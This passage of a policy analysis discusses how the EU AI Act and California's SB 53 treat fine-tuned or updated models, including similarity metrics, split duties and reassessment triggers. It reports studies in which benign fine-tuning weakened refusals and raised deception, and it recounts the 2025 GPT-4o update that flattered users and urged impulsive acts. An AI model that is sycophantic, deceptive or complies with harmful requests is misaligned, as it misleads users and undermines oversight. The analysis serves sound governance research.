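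Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two unrelated models that are as accurate as these two but spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. CAPA is observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by the largest value that difference could take. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the models agree as much as unrelated ones would.

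Suppose each question has four options and both models give the right answer a probability of 80 per cent on average. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 for the right answers plus 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3 for the wrong ones, or about 0.65. If observed agreement is 0.90, CAPA is 0.25 ÷ 0.35, or about 0.71.

The correction for chance matters because two very good models agree on most questions by being right. CAPA also treats two different wrong answers as disagreement, which some older measures do not. But under CAPA's formula, an uncertain model doesn't fully agree even with itself. In an extreme case, a model that assigns a probability of exactly 80 per cent to the right answer on every four-option question, and splits the rest evenly, scores 0 against a perfect copy of itself. Regulators would therefore have to set a threshold relative to the original model's score against itself. They could instead use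 only each model's preferred answer, but this discards information and was less informative in the experiments of Goel and colleagues.

"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" found that the mistakes of leading models become more alike as the models become more capable. Two models from different companies could therefore score as fairly similar on CAPA, the paper's measure of model similarity, so a high score is weak evidence that one is a version of the other.

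Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer capability profiles to CAPA for general-purpose models, which the AI Act defines by their wide range of abilities. CAPA depends heavily on which test questions are chosen, and covering everything such a model can do would take an impractical number of questions.

### The missing threshold

Pacchiardi and colleagues set no threshold for either measure. They call setting one "mostly a policy choice" and say that regulators may first need data on how many altered models each possible threshold would cover. Any threshold would at least have to exceed the random variation between two tests of the same model.

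The hardest part of measuring change by behaviour is deciding how large a change must be to count legally. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) works through a case in which fine-tuning cut the rate at which a model recommended urgent medical care from 29.0 to 10.8 per cent. The paper can offer these figures only as evidence, because the Act's definition of a substantial modification, which applies to high-risk AI systems, contains no numerical threshold.

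### A model that learns one dangerous subject

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on virology until it can give expert help with dangerous viruses but is no better at anything else. Its scores for search, comprehension, learning and reasoning may hardly move, and the L1 distance would then be close to zero. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept this result and say that profiles are unsuitable if regulators want to count a model as new when it has improved only at a few specific tasks.

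CAPA would do better, but only if enough of the questions test the ability that changed. If 20 questions in a general test of 1,000 were on virology, changing all 20 answers would lower observed agreement by at most 2 percentage points. If every question were on virology, a rise from 40 to 90 per cent correct would mean that at least half the answers had changed.

A regulator would therefore need to test each dangerous subject separately and limit the change in each one instead of the total change. It would also have to know in advance which subjects to test. Pacchiardi and colleagues do not address this, since their study does not cover which changes turn a model into one with systemic risk.

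### A model that refuses less often

A model can also keep all its abilities but become more willing to use them for harm. Researchers call such tendencies propensities. Neither a capability profile nor CAPA on ordinary test questions would reveal that a model had stopped refusing dangerous requests. Recent experiments suggest that this change happens often.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless data to produce 138 versions, then gave each version 288 harmful requests. In 84 versions, the share of requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B originally complied with 0.7 per cent of the requests. After it was fine-tuned on general instructions and answers, using a method that adjusts only a small set of added weights,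 it complied with between 34 and 59 per cent. When it was fine-tuned instead on mathematics problems or medical exam questions, using the same method, it complied with less than 1.5 per cent.

Each version trained on only 1,600 examples. Even at 1,000 tokens per example, that is 1.6 million tokens, while passing the one-third threshold for the 70-billion-parameter model would take 5 trillion.

Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each original model's internal activity to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and it worked just as well on every fine-tuned version. Fine-tuning had therefore preserved the information about which requests were harmful but changed how the models used it, which supports treating propensities separately from capabilities.

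Fine-tuning can affect much more than refusals. Science in Poland reports that a team led by Jan Betley trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks with insecure solutions, and the model then gave wrong or disturbing answers to unrelated questions about 20 per cent of the time. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) studied this effect, known as emergent misalignment, in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open models separately on each of 13 datasets and compared the 104 resulting models with the originals. The tests covered eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and discrimination, and left out questions on the subject of the fine-tuning.

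The table shows averages over the 13 datasets for four of the models. A score of 0 means the model behaved no worse than before, and 1 means it became as bad as the test can measure.

| Model | Change in capability tests | Change in misbehaviour | Change in deception alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | −6.7 points | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.7 points | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 points | 0.08 | 0.43 |
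| Qwen3.8 27B | +0.2 points | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Llama and Gemma matter most here, because a regulator who looked only at capabilities would have seen almost no change. The deception figures need some caution, since the original models already answered 46 to 70 per cent of the questions deceptively and so had less room to get worse. Domingues and colleagues also chose datasets likely to cause misbehaviour, so their results show how large the changes can be. The results of Cao and colleagues, who used ordinary data, are better evidence of how easily a company could cause such a change by accident.

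Pacchiardi and colleagues mention that propensities could be added to the profile but leave this to future work. Some of them have since started this work. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) point out that more ability is always better for a task, but both too much and too little of a propensity can cause failure. A model that is too cautious won't answer questions it could answer, and one that is too bold will attempt questions it can't. They therefore estimate, for each question, the range a model's propensity must fall within for the model to succeed.

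They tested four propensities, including risk aversion and the tendency to answer questions beyond the model's knowledge, and used instructions to strengthen or weaken each one in the models. The measured values usually changed as intended. Adding propensities to capabilities slightly improved predictions of how models would perform on unfamiliar benchmarks. This is encouraging, but they did not test refusal of harmful requests, and they changed the models' behaviour through instructions instead of fine-tuning.

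Adding propensities to an L1 distance would be a mistake even with good measurements, because a regulator would have to decide how many points of reasoning ability are worth a 30-point fall in refusals, and a small total could still hide a serious change. Domingues and colleagues found that a single score can also hide differences between kinds of misbehaviour. They compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on a widely used eight-question test, and 68 per cent of the pairs differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misbehaviour. Separate limits for refusal and a few other important behaviours would be simpler and safer.

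### Predicting the change from the modification

Testing every modified model is a lot of work, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider proxies, which are facts about the modification that might predict its effect. The one-third rule is one such proxy. The researchers list five: the modification's monetary cost, the computation it uses, the amount of data, the variety of the data, and the strength of the change, such as the number of weights it affects. All five apply to fine-tuning, but only strength applies to quantisation.

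No proxy has an obvious link to behaviour. Some fine-tuning methods achieve the same result with much less computation than others. It is also much easier to remove skills from a model than to add them, so two modifications of equal size can have very different effects. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore propose to establish the link by experiment, separately for each common method:

1. Choose the measures that describe the modification, such as the number of bits per weight after quantisation.
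2. Design experiments that vary these measures systematically.
3. Run the experiments on several models.
4. Measure how far each model's capability profile moved.
5. If the measures predict the movement well enough, translate the threshold for profiles into a threshold for the proxy.

For quantisation, they suggest storing a few models at 8, 6 and 4 bits per weight and running the ADeLe battery on each version. If 4-bit versions reliably stayed well below the threshold, nobody would have to test them individually.

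Measuring change by behaviour seems most promising for compression. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (2026) found that different models lose their capabilities in a similar order when researchers compress or damage them.

Fine-tuning is much less predictable, at least for refusals. In their main experiments, Cao and colleagues fine-tuned every version of a model with the same method, number of steps and number of examples, yet some datasets weakened its refusals and others did not. The type of data wasn't a perfect guide either, because the mathematics problems weakened refusals in one of the eight models. When they repeated a run, changing only the random starting conditions, compliance differed by up to 26 percentage points. For 4 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, some repeats passed the 10-point mark and others did not. No proxy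 based on the size of a modification could have separated these cases.

Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, found similar variation in 2,124 training runs of models that detect made-up answers. With one procedure, most runs scored about 0.97, but roughly one in five fell below the required standard and several did little better than guessing. These were narrow classifiers, so the failure rates may not carry over to general-purpose models. Still, a company that retrains a model for each customer can't rely on testing one result, and a regulator that approves a type of change in advance would have the same problem. To be 95 per cent confident that a procedure fails less than 5 per cent of the time, someone would have to run it 59 times without a failure, which is feasible for a small classifier but impractical for a large model.

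### Cost, choice of benchmarks and timing

Pacchiardi and colleagues concede that measuring behaviour "may be moderately burdensome" unless researchers find good proxies. A small firm is more likely to lack people who can run the tests properly and interpret the results than money for the computation. If the 70-billion-parameter model used 1,000 tokens on each of 16,000 questions, it would need about 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP, or two hours on one A100 chip at full rated speed. Most companies could afford this even if the real figure were 50 times higher. If regulators also used the ADeLe scores to decide which models are general-purpose, as the companion study proposes, the original provider would already have a profile for comparison.

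Detecting a small change in behaviour takes many test questions. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026), 150 prompts were not enough to tell whether a 4-point difference between two builds of a small model was real. Refusal rates alone can also mislead. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned GPT-4o mini still refused most harmful requests but, unlike the original model, sometimes produced threats and sexual insults when it did answer.

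A more serious objection concerns the choice of benchmarks. Burden and colleagues admit that a different selection of domains would be defensible, and a company near a threshold would favour whichever tests showed the least change. A mandatory standard set of tests would prevent this, but companies could train their models on the published questions. Burden and colleagues recommend replacing questions regularly and restricting access to some of them. A regulator with a secret set of questions could also check the results that companies report.

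Behavioural tests can only be run after a modification, which is a bigger problem for regulators than for modifiers. A modifier only has duties once it puts the model on the market, so it can still test the finished model before release. Williams and colleagues note that many developers already run general benchmarks that could serve the purpose. The main drawback for a modifier is that it can't know beforehand whether a planned project will make it a provider. Regulators lose the early warning that compute thresholds provide.

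Testing before release is not enough for a model that keeps learning from its users. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, consider it infeasible to test such a system after every change, especially if each user's copy learns separately. They propose letting copies learn from simulated users before release, testing them at regular intervals, and using the results to train a program that forecasts how a deployed copy will change. They warn that the forecasts could fail if tiny differences in experience grow into large differences in behaviour, or if the simulations miss some of the behaviours a copy could develop. Their remedies include limiting how much a system can learn so that forecasts stay reliable, and pausing or reversing its learning when they become unreliable.

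## Dividing duties between original developers and modifiers

Measuring a modification by the computation it used or by how it changed the model's behaviour can determine whether the modifier becomes a provider, but not who should test the derivative, document it and pay for any harm it does. The original developer knows how it built the model and the modifier knows what it changed, but often neither knows enough about the other's work to judge the derivative.

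### A few base models with many derivatives

The Hugging Face website had more than 2 million public models in 2025, and Hugging Face (2026) reports that its users increasingly publish derivatives of existing ones. Most derivatives come from a few families. According to Constellation Research, in August 2026 the company counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and 82,506 of Google's models. Users had added between 180 and 210 Qwen derivatives a day since January.

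Counts of derivative models vary with the definition. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* reports that in mid-2025 over 113,000 models used Qwen as a base and over 200,000 carried a Qwen tag, which only shows that they were labelled as Qwen models. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) used a stricter definition that excluded derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies that had only been repackaged to run on personal computers. By their count, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026, while the share of Meta's Llama fell from a peak of 44 per cent to 11 per cent.

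Many derivatives descend from other derivatives. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the family trees of 1.86 million models, using the links that developers record on Hugging Face. One IBM language model had 146 derivatives across five generations. Of these, 18 came directly from IBM's base model, and the other 128 descended from two of those 18. Some families were nearly 40 generations deep. The real trees are probably larger, because developers don't always record which model they started from.

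### What each side doesn't know

A modifier often has little information about the model it starts from. About a third of the models that Laufer and colleagues examined had no model card, the document that describes a model's uses, performance and risks. Half of the existing cards had fewer than about 240 words, and cards tended to get shorter from one generation to the next. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that models whose developers disclosed the training data fell from 79 per cent of Hugging Face downloads in 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025.

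Modifying a model can weaken its safeguards, and a modifier that doesn't know how the original developer built them may not notice. A modifier with access only through an online service may also be unable to repair them.

The original developer knows the base model well but can't predict everything that others will do to it, and it may never hear of most derivatives. Alibaba could test some common kinds of fine-tuning before releasing a Qwen model, but it could hardly examine 200 new derivatives a day afterwards.

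### What recital 109 leaves to document

The AI Act keeps a modifier's duties in proportion mainly through recital 109. When someone modifies or fine-tunes a model, the recital limits their duties as a provider to that modification. For example, they can add information about the changes and the new training data to the existing technical documentation.

The recital doesn't specify whether "the provider" means only the original developer or also anyone else who modifies the model. Hacker and Holweg (2025), in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, argue for the broader reading because the original developer often won't know about the modification. In their example, an organisation uses hate speech to fine-tune a model with systemic risk, and under the narrower reading nobody would have to assess the result. The Commission also applies the recital to modifiers, but only those that have become providers,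 normally by passing the one-third threshold.

Suppose a company trains the published 70-billion-parameter model on another 6 trillion tokens of mostly medical text. The original developer used 15 trillion, so the company passes the threshold of 5 trillion and becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines, it then has to:

- write technical documentation about the modification for the authorities;
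- give information about the modification to firms that build the model into products;
- adopt a copyright policy and publish a training summary, both covering only the new data;
- appoint an EU representative if it is based elsewhere.

The company does not have to describe the original 15 trillion tokens, which it may know nothing about. *Governance-as-Code* (2026), a framework for automating compliance with the Act's rules for high-risk systems, divides the work similarly. A company that adapts another developer's model documents its fine-tuning data and any document collection its product searches. For the rest, it passes on the original provider's documentation.

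This arrangement works only if the original provider has written documentation. Most open-source providers don't have to, and providers of older models have until August 2027. A hospital that buys the medical model could therefore receive a good account of the last 6 trillion tokens of training and hardly anything about the first 15 trillion. If the modifier also uses an open-source licence, it has to produce only the copyright policy and the training summary.

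It is also unclear how much testing counts as information "on the modification". The better reading is that the medical company should report test results for the whole modified model, even though it only has to describe its own training data. Reporting only the improvement in medical knowledge would leave out any changes the new training made to how the model behaves on other subjects.

A company can owe documentation for a model it hasn't changed. If a developer outside the EU clearly excludes the EU market when it distributes a model, but another company builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU, the European Commission treats the second company as the model's provider. Recital 109, which limits a modifier's duties to the modification, seems not to reduce these duties, because the company has modified nothing.

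### Full duties when the original model has systemic risk

The recital also helps modifiers much less if the original model has systemic risk. Suppose a developer publishes a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and another company modifies it using another 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The second company then becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk. It must notify the Commission and fulfil all the duties in Article 55, including adversarial testing and cybersecurity. The guidelines do not limit these duties to the modification.

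The original developer and the modifier can each describe the training data they used, but they can't divide the model's risk this way. A dangerous ability may combine knowledge from the original training with skills from the later training, so somebody has to test the finished model. The modifier can do this, although it may lack useful records, such as which dangerous material the original developer removed from the training data. Williams and colleagues suggest that before lawmakers can reasonably impose duties on modifiers, they may have to require original developers to share relevant documentation.

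The cost is probably not a serious objection here. A modification of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would occupy about 58,000 A100 chips for a week at full rated speed, so any company making one has a large budget. The sudden jump in duties at the one-third threshold is harder to justify, since a company just below it would probably owe nothing even if its changes were more dangerous.

### Regulating modifiers, original developers or neither

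Williams and colleagues compare three compatible approaches that don't rely on a single threshold. Governments could regulate modifiers directly, require original developers to reduce the risks of modification, or add no new duties and rely on liability law and voluntary guidance.

If modifiers have duties of their own, a regulator can act directly against whoever made a dangerous change, without asking the original developer to intervene. These duties could be fairly light. A modifier might have to add to the original documentation, avoid training on material about biological or chemical weapons, or show that its version stays within the original developer's safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is acceptably safe). Even if modifiers only had to register, regulators would learn more about who modifies models and how.

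The main difficulty with placing duties on modifiers is how many of them there are. If every Qwen derivative needed a review, the 36 people in the AI Office's evaluation unit would each receive five or six new models a day, not counting derivatives of other model families. Start-ups might leave the market because of the cost of compliance, or ignore the rules because they expect no enforcement. Many modifiers also lack the expertise to write a good safety case, and some can't identify the risks they have created.

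Far fewer companies would have to comply if duties fell on original developers rather than modifiers. Derivatives are also concentrated among a few companies' models, which makes this approach more attractive. Precautions by Alibaba, Google and Meta alone would affect most of the new derivatives that Lambert and Brand counted. Developers also have relevant experience. Many say they monitor customers, restrict fine-tuning through their own services and include a safety margin when they test a model's capabilities.

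The margin has to be large because cheap changes to a finished model can improve it as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. The developer of the 70-billion-parameter model would have to consider whether the model would still be safe if it performed like one trained with 3 × 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

A regulator that has authority only over original developers can't stop a modifier who defeats the developers' precautions. A developer could even set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the law forbids the parent company to do. Developers might also respond to a duty to take precautions by banning useful modifications or storing customers' conversations for long periods.

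A developer that publishes a model's weights has few ways to influence what happens after release. It can prohibit some modifications in the licence. But Laufer and colleagues found that derivatives tend to have more permissive licences than the models they came from, sometimes contrary to the original terms, so a prohibition may disappear after a generation or two. A prohibition could also disqualify the model from the EU's open-source exemption, which requires a licence that lets anyone modify the model freely. The European Commission accepts proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses, but does not clearly extend this to dangerous modifications.

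Tort law, which covers compensation for wrongful harm, already requires people to take reasonable care. It can deal with risks that legislators didn't foresee, and it leaves alone the great majority of modifications, which harm nobody. Voluntary guidance lets a government test requirements before making them compulsory, and may also influence what courts regard as reasonable care.

The weakness of liability law is that the injured person usually has to prove that a developer was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm. If the model is a fifth-generation derivative, that person could have to find out which of five changes was responsible, using records that other people hold. Compensation is also a poor remedy for a catastrophe. The drawback of guidance is that modifiers can ignore it.

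Williams and colleagues conclude that governments should issue guidance in any case. Rules for original developers should require them to consider how others might modify their models and to take feasible precautions. Governments should then watch for harm from modified models before deciding whether to regulate modifiers as well. The researchers expect that a small group of modifiers will eventually need duties. Those that knowingly altered safeguards, or had other reasons to expect unacceptable risk, would register with an authority and describe the original model, their changes and their plans. They would also have to show that the risk had not become unacceptable or that they had dealt with it, for example by using the model only in a restricted environment.

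This order seems sensible for most modifications, but regulators who wait for evidence of harm might see little of it even if harm were common, because it is hard to trace harm to a modification. A duty to register large modifications of the most capable models would be a small burden and would help regulators find out whether such harm is common.

### Hacker and Holweg's federated compliance

Hacker and Holweg propose "federated compliance", in which each company in the chain checks its own contribution and the companies use common tests. They wrote in response to the Commission's April 2025 draft, which already contained the one-third rule for modifiers. In their view, a modifier under this rule either becomes a provider, with all the duties that follow, or has no duties as a model developer.

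They would create two intermediate tracks. A company that makes a substantial modification would evaluate the risks before release, in proportion to what it had changed. A company that makes a minor one would skip this evaluation but would consider the likely consequences, keep records and remain liable for harm. A modification would count as substantial if it exceeded the compute threshold or if the review of likely consequences revealed a major risk.

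Joint testing is the most practical part of the proposal:

1. The original developer tests the base model under general conditions and documents the results.
2. The modifier repeats the same tests on its own version and adds tests for the intended use.
3. The companies compare the results to find out where each problem came from.

Suppose an insurer fine-tunes a chatbot to decide who qualifies for car insurance, and the chatbot discriminates against some customers. If the original model discriminates in the same way, its provider is responsible. If only the fine-tuned version discriminates, the insurer is responsible because its data is the likely cause. If the fine-tuning made an existing problem worse, both may be liable.

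The comparison needs enough test questions. If the original model gave a discriminatory answer once in 1,000 cases and the modified one three times, the companies would need about 8,000 answers from each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A program could collect these fairly cheaply if someone had designed the right questions.

Comparative testing works less well when a modifier removes a safeguard. If the original model refuses to explain how to make a weapon and the modified one explains it, the comparison suggests that the modifier is responsible. But the information came from the original training, and the original developer may have known how easily others could remove the refusal. Hacker and Holweg recognise that developers can be liable for failing to guard against foreseeable misuse or alteration. A court would need to apply that principle alongside the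 test results, because otherwise original developers would have little reason to make their safeguards hard to remove.

Hacker and Holweg suggest a voluntary repository in which providers deposit the original versions of their models, so that these are still available for comparison years later. This is technically easy, since a 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. If a provider deposited nothing, a court would presume that the fault lay in the original model until the provider showed otherwise, for instance by letting a neutral expert test the model in confidence. This presumption would need new legislation.

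They also want a voluntary register where modifiers record the main features of their models. Hugging Face already has some of this information, but its records are incomplete. Even honest modifiers leave gaps, and those with something to hide have a reason not to register. Cursor at first didn't mention that it had built Composer 2 on another company's model. A voluntary register would probably be more useful for sharing information among responsible companies than for finding irresponsible ones.

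Small firms that mainly adapt existing models would follow a shorter procedure. They would review the likely consequences, follow an established code of conduct and fill in standard documentation templates. Hacker and Holweg would not reduce these firms' liability, because a defective product does the same damage whoever made it. This is fair in principle, but a small firm may be unable to pay for serious harm. It would therefore be safer to limit the shorter procedure to low-risk modifications by small firms.

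Liability matters in this scheme because it continues to apply when the AI Act's duties do not. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 2026, treats a company as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it. The company is liable only for defects in the part it affected. The directive covers death, injury, damage to consumers' property and loss of their data. Victims of discrimination or defamation must rely on national law, and the Commission has withdrawn a proposal that would have helped them prove their claims.

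Hacker and Holweg argue that a modifier that becomes a provider under the AI Act should automatically count as a manufacturer under the directive. But the European Commission states that its guidelines do not apply to liability law. A court could therefore treat a company as a manufacturer even if its modification was far below the one-third threshold.

### Published weights and hosted fine-tuning compared

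How well each scheme works depends on who controls the weights. Suppose the insurer starts from a model with systemic risk, trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens of old customer conversations. The fine-tuning uses far less than a third of the original compute. The insurer could download published weights and train them on its own machines, or it could send the conversations to the original developer's fine-tuning service and use the resulting model over the internet without receiving the weights.

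| Scheme | Published weights | Developer's own service |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | The insurer is the modifier but not a provider | The developer may count as the modifier, which would make the result a version of its own model |
| Duties on modifiers | The insurer can test the model and retrain it to fix problems | The insurer can test the model's answers but depends on the developer for many repairs |
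| Duties on the original developer | Mostly precautions before release, such as trial modifications and a safety margin | The developer can also vet customers, screen their data, test the result and withdraw it |
| Liability law | The insurer holds most of the evidence about the change | Both hold evidence, and their contract may decide who bears the cost |
| Comparative testing by Hacker and Holweg | The insurer can keep a copy of the original | The developer must keep the original version available |

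With hosted fine-tuning, the original developer should have most of the duties for the safety of the model itself, because it has the weights, the new data and the means to stop serving a dangerous version. It can also run the same safety tests automatically on every customer's model, which it couldn't do for derivatives it never sees. But it may not know how a customer will use the model, so an insurer that fine-tunes a chatbot, for example, should still check that the chatbot treats the insurer's own customers fairly.

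Hosted services also benefit most from the repository, because a developer that keeps updating its base model may retire the version the insurer started from, and nobody outside the company could then repeat the comparison. But companies that keep their weights secret are the least likely to deposit them, so the option of confidential testing by a neutral expert is important.

If the original developer publishes the model's weights, it has to do most of its work before release, because it can't recall the model afterwards. It can publish a corrected version but can't make the insurer install it. After release, the insurer is in the best position to find and fix problems, and Williams and colleagues note that access to the weights may make a modifier better at this than a customer of an online service. So it would be reasonable to expect more of the insurer in this case, at least a review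 of consequences and a comparison with the original model. The EU's rules for general-purpose models currently require neither, because the modification is so small.

Neither arrangement deals fully with people who intend to cause harm. A hosted service can close their accounts, although researchers have evaded one company's checks on fine-tuning data. Someone who downloads the weights needs no account and can ignore any duty to register or test, so only the developer's decisions before publication can reduce that risk.

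A third company may also host the weights, as Fireworks did for Cursor. The host may be able to suspend a dangerous model, even though it neither designed the original nor chose the changes. Hacker and Holweg would give hosts duties similar to those the EU's Digital Services Act gives online platforms, such as publishing transparency reports and giving people a way to report harmful models. Williams and colleagues leave the regulation of hosts to further research.

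## When an update calls for a new safety assessment

Those responsible for a model's safety need to know when an earlier assessment no longer holds. A developer that releases two versions a year can assess each one thoroughly, but online services may change their models every week. Companies can follow the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Code's text, as given in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, treats 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations of systemic risk. A provider that evaluated every weekly update for four weeks would always have four evaluations running and would release each improvement four weeks late.

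Rules therefore have to specify which changes require a new assessment. Some require one when a developer releases a substantially changed model, while others impose a continuous duty, with full reviews on set occasions. Companies have also used measured progress in training to decide when to reassess, and product-safety law lets a manufacturer agree on a plan of changes in advance. An update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 is a good test of all these approaches.

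### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT, without changing the model's name. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, and OpenAI later said it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Within three days the company had rewritten the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem and begun restoring the previous version.

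OpenAI explained in May that it had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal in reinforcement learning, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed this signal had weakened the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released the update anyway. None of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy specifically.

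Neither SB 53 nor the EU's rules for general-purpose models applied in April 2025, so the case can only show what such rules would have required. The case is hard because the update changed the model's tendencies much more than its capabilities.

### California's "substantially modified version"

Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model "or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). An analysis for the California Legislature describes the report as due before deployment. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) says the report is due "by the time" of deployment, which is closer to the final text because the Act also accepts a report published at the same time as the model.

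The Act does not define "substantially modified". Large developers, those above its revenue threshold, must instead explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide that a model has changed enough to need a new report. Each therefore writes its own test and has to follow it. Smaller frontier developers don't have to publish a framework, so outsiders may not know what test they use.

A large company can also change its test. If it makes a "material modification" to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. DLA Piper points out that the Act does not define this phrase either.

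This freedom has some merit, because a fixed definition would probably have been wrong for some kinds of update. But it also means that two companies could treat the same change differently. If the GPT-4o update used little additional training, a developer that measures modifications by computation would not have counted it, while one that measures behaviour, including sycophancy, might have.

A transparency proposal on the website of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a narrower trigger than SB 53: companies would publish documentation for a new model or when they add "a substantial and new capability" to an existing one. An update that only made a model more sycophantic, or less likely to refuse dangerous requests, would add no capability, so it would need no new documentation. SB 53's wording is better here because a developer can substantially modify a model without adding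 a capability.

Neither text specifies which earlier version a new version should be compared with. If a developer compares each weekly version with the one from the week before, it may never find a substantial modification, even if the model changes completely over a year. A sensible framework would have developers compare each version with the last one that had a transparency report.

Even a broad reading of the phrase would probably not have stopped the GPT-4o update. The transparency report covers matters such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, but that category is too narrow to include sycophancy. A developer could have published a complete report without testing whether its model flattered people.

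### Continuous assessment under the EU Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act contains the duties for models with systemic risk but sets no timetable for assessing those models. The Code of Practice sets one for the companies that sign it. Other providers must show that they comply in some other adequate way.

The Code separates frequent, simple checks from full assessments. Signatories carry out the simple checks, which can be automated, at trigger points that they choose and justify in their safety frameworks. The trigger points can depend on the time since the last check, the training computation, the number of people with access to the model, or the computation available when the model runs. If the results are worrying, the signatory must look more closely or start a full assessment.

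In a full assessment, the provider identifies the systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. The provider must carry out a full assessment before first placing the model on the market and again whenever it has to update its Model Report, the document in which it explains to the AI Office why the risks are acceptable.

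A provider has to update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that this explanation has been "materially undermined". The Code's examples include:

- further training, new tools or more computation at the time of use that materially changes the model's abilities or tendencies;
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems;
- a serious incident or near miss involving this model or a similar one;
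- new evidence or better test methods suggesting that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate.

The report must also list foreseeable conditions under which the provider's reasoning would no longer hold, and the provider must update the report if one of them occurs. For example, a provider might write that its conclusions about cyberattacks assume that the model can't run programs unsupervised. If the provider later offered a version that could, it would have to update the report. The Code thus covers the earlier example of an unchanged model that gains a web browser and a payment account.

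The deadline for an update depends on its cause. If the provider deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an updated report, it must finish both the full assessment and the new report before making the change available. If the cause is an incident or a new discovery, it has a "reasonable" time. The provider must get the updated report to the AI Office within five business days of approving it internally. If the office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider can take up to 15 more business days, as long as it sends an interim report immediately.

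The provider doesn't have to repeat parts of an assessment that are still appropriate. If an update affects only long programming tasks, for instance, the provider might repeat its tests for cyberattacks and keep the earlier results on biological weapons. This makes frequent updates more practical, but the provider first needs good evidence that the effects are that narrow. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals on unrelated subjects, so a developer's intentions are poor evidence of an update's effects.

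The Code also requires a provider to send an updated report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months, whether or not anyone has noticed a problem. A model that changes every week could go through about 26 versions in that time, none of them important enough to trigger a review on its own. One objection is that a fixed schedule takes safety staff away from their work to write redundant documents, but the rule does not apply if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools are unchanged, or if the provider will release a more capable model within a month. A provider that keeps changing its best model will usually have something new to report.

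Under these rules, OpenAI would arguably have needed a full assessment before releasing the GPT-4o update, because further training materially changed how the model behaved. But the duty depends on what the provider has reason to believe, and most of OpenAI's tests suggested nothing was wrong. The expert testers' doubts might have been enough to require a closer look.

The update might still have passed a full assessment. Every signatory to the Code must consider four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Code describes manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, which is a poor fit for a model that flatters users unintentionally. Providers must also look for other risks, including risks to public mental health, and sycophancy is more likely to belong there.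 The Code's monitoring rules, which list user feedback as a possible method, would have been the most reliable protection, but they would have worked only after release, as users' complaints did in 2025.

### Lighter treatment for "similarly safe or safer" models

Some updates make a model cheaper or more cautious without making it more capable. The Code reduces a provider's work for such an update if the new version is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

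A reference model must normally have completed a full assessment, and the AI Office must have received its report. A model that was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 also qualifies. In both cases, the provider needs detailed knowledge of the model and must have no other reason to think that its risks are unacceptable. The provider then compares the new version with the reference model separately for each systemic risk:

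1. It must foresee no materially different way in which the harm could occur.
2. The new version must score no higher on simple tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to that risk, apart from a negligible margin of error. The provider can disregard small gains that don't materially increase the risk.
3. The provider must know of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially increase the risk.

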